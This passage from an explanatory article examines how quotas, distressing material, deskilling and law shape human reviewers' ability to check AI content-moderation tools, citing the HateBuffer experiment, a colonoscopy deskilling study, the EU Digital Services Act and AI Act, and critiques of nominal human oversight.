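Override accuracy can also mislead when managers treat it as a target. Suppose Ben suspects that 60 more labels are wrong, and he is right about 70% of them. Reversing all 60 would correct 42 errors and introduce 18, a net gain of 24 correct decisions, but his override accuracy would fall from 90% to 75%. If his bonus depends on override accuracy, he will leave those labels alone.

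### Quotas and time limits

A target that looks only slightly higher can remove most of the time for checking. In a hypothetical example, a moderator works seven hours and needs 15 seconds to judge a post by its text, plus another 30 to check it by reading the thread. With a target of 1,000 posts, she has time to check 340 of them, or 34%. Raising the target by 40%, to 1,400 posts, leaves her time to check only 140, or 10%.

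A moderator with a speed target will probably save time first on posts where the tool's label looks plausible, including those with its most misleading errors. If the software also requires a written reason for reversing a label but not for accepting one, agreeing becomes even easier. A platform can instead require a reason for a random share of both kinds of decision. It can also exclude queues with high error rates, such as dialect posts, from the target.

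### Distressing material and softened text

Research that Park and colleagues review links reading abuse all day to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and finds that the strain drives some moderators to quit. When a moderator who speaks a rare dialect leaves, the team may have no one left to check the tool on posts in that dialect. Distress might also discourage moderators from opening threads where they expect more abuse, though this is a guess and not one of the review's findings.

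The HateBuffer system softens hateful text before a moderator reads it. A grey box covers the name of the group under attack, and a language model rewrites offensive phrases in milder words. In the full version, clicking on either reveals the original.

In one experiment, 80 people acted as moderators on a fictional news site and judged comments from a set of 100. A control group read the originals. A second group saw comments with the target hidden, and a third saw comments with the target hidden and the wording made milder. A fourth saw the same versions as the third but could reveal the originals.

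The softened text didn't measurably reduce fatigue or improve people's mood. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in all four groups, and the two groups that saw rewritten phrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments. In interviews, participants still described the system as a buffer that gave them time to prepare, and they felt it kept them from coming to see hateful opinions as normal.

With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in mood, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. It also used a single simulated task, while the harm to working moderators builds up over months. So the result doesn't rule out a benefit. It suggests that softening text needn't reduce accuracy much, at least on comments like these.

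Participants who read softened text rated the comments as less severe, which would matter on a platform where the penalty depends on severity. Softening also puts calibrated reliance at risk. If the language model mistakes a greeting in dialect for an insult, it may rewrite the greeting as a mild insult, and the moderator then judges the tool's misreading. Hiding a group name can also conceal that the writer is using a reclaimed word for herself. Moderators therefore need the button that reveals the original, and should probably use it before every removal in a language the tool handles poorly.

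### Losing the skill to check

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, describes a different problem. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the machine and step in when it fails. But the operators no longer practise the work, so their skills have declined by the time they have to take over. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation than before it.

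In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported evidence of this from medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors involved had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

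| Examinations | Patients | Found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the tool | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the tool | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have grown used to waiting for the highlights and searched less actively without them.

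The study was observational, though, and other things changed at the same time. The centres recorded 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed too. Even with the tool, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived. Lost skill could explain part of that drop, but so could a heavier workload or healthier patients. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, although habits can change faster.

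Unlike doctors who use AI during colonoscopy, moderators get more practice on hard cases if the AI settles the easy ones alone. But they also see fewer ordinary posts, and may forget how people in a community joke and argue when nothing is wrong. Moderators who see an AI label on every post are in a situation closer to the doctors'.

A platform may already hide the label on a random share of posts to test its display. Doing so also keeps moderators in practice and shows whether their unaided accuracy is falling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 80%, the platform needs about 900 unlabeled posts from before the drop and 900 from after. If one post in twenty has no label, a moderator who handles 1,000 posts a week will review 900 unlabeled ones in 18 weeks, and a team of ten will do so in about two.

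Reviewers' loss of skill would also affect the tests that justify handing more work to AI. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares its models with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If those reviewers get less practice every year, a model could outperform them without having improved.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically but sets a stricter rule for complaints. Under Article 20, users whose posts are removed and people whose reports are rejected have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform can't decide these complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. "Supervise" could mean that a person has to read every complaint, or only that staff oversee a system that handles them. Small companies are mostly exempt.

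A person who reads a complaint needs enough information to judge it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, recommends in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that users be able to add context when they appeal, for example that a post was satire or condemned what it quoted. Slaughter and May, a law firm, reports a preliminary finding by the European Commission that Meta's procedure for challenging decisions does not comply with the Act.

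The Act also requires platforms to disclose information that would help outsiders judge a moderation team. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, this includes the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation and, for very large platforms, the qualifications and languages of their moderators. Article 42 requires those platforms to break down staffing and accuracy by official EU language. This requirement covers Maltese but not Arabic, Turkish or Amharic, which many people in Europe also use online, and it doesn't distinguish dialects.

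Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, which the article calls automation bias. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

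Article 14 will generally not cover a tool that labels posts, because ordinary content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses. It might cover some of the software that manages moderators, since the list includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A system that scores each moderator's overrides and uses the scores to assign posts could qualify. The law's protection against over-reliance on AI would then apply to decisions about moderators but generally not to decisions about users' posts.

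### A reviewer in name only

Some critics doubt that requiring a human reviewer achieves much. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person in an automated system to the part of a car built to absorb a crash, because the nearest human takes the blame when the system fails, even if she had little control over it. A moderator with 15 seconds per post and a label already on the screen is in that position, since her name is on the decision but the platform chose the tool and the target.

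In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use.

A weak human check may leave users worse off than no check if the platform accepts a worse tool because a person signs off on the results. The usual argument for a weak check is that the reviewer may catch an absurd error and gives users someone to appeal to, but this holds only if the platform would have used the same tool in the same way without the reviewer.

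Human oversight can be real, and a platform can test whether it is. Green himself proposes that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. A moderation team could do this by measuring the share of the tool's errors that its reviewers correct. Ana corrects 72%, which is evidence of control. Ben corrects 12%, so the platform shouldn't describe his work as human review until it has found out whether he lacks the time, the knowledge of the language or the authority to disagree.
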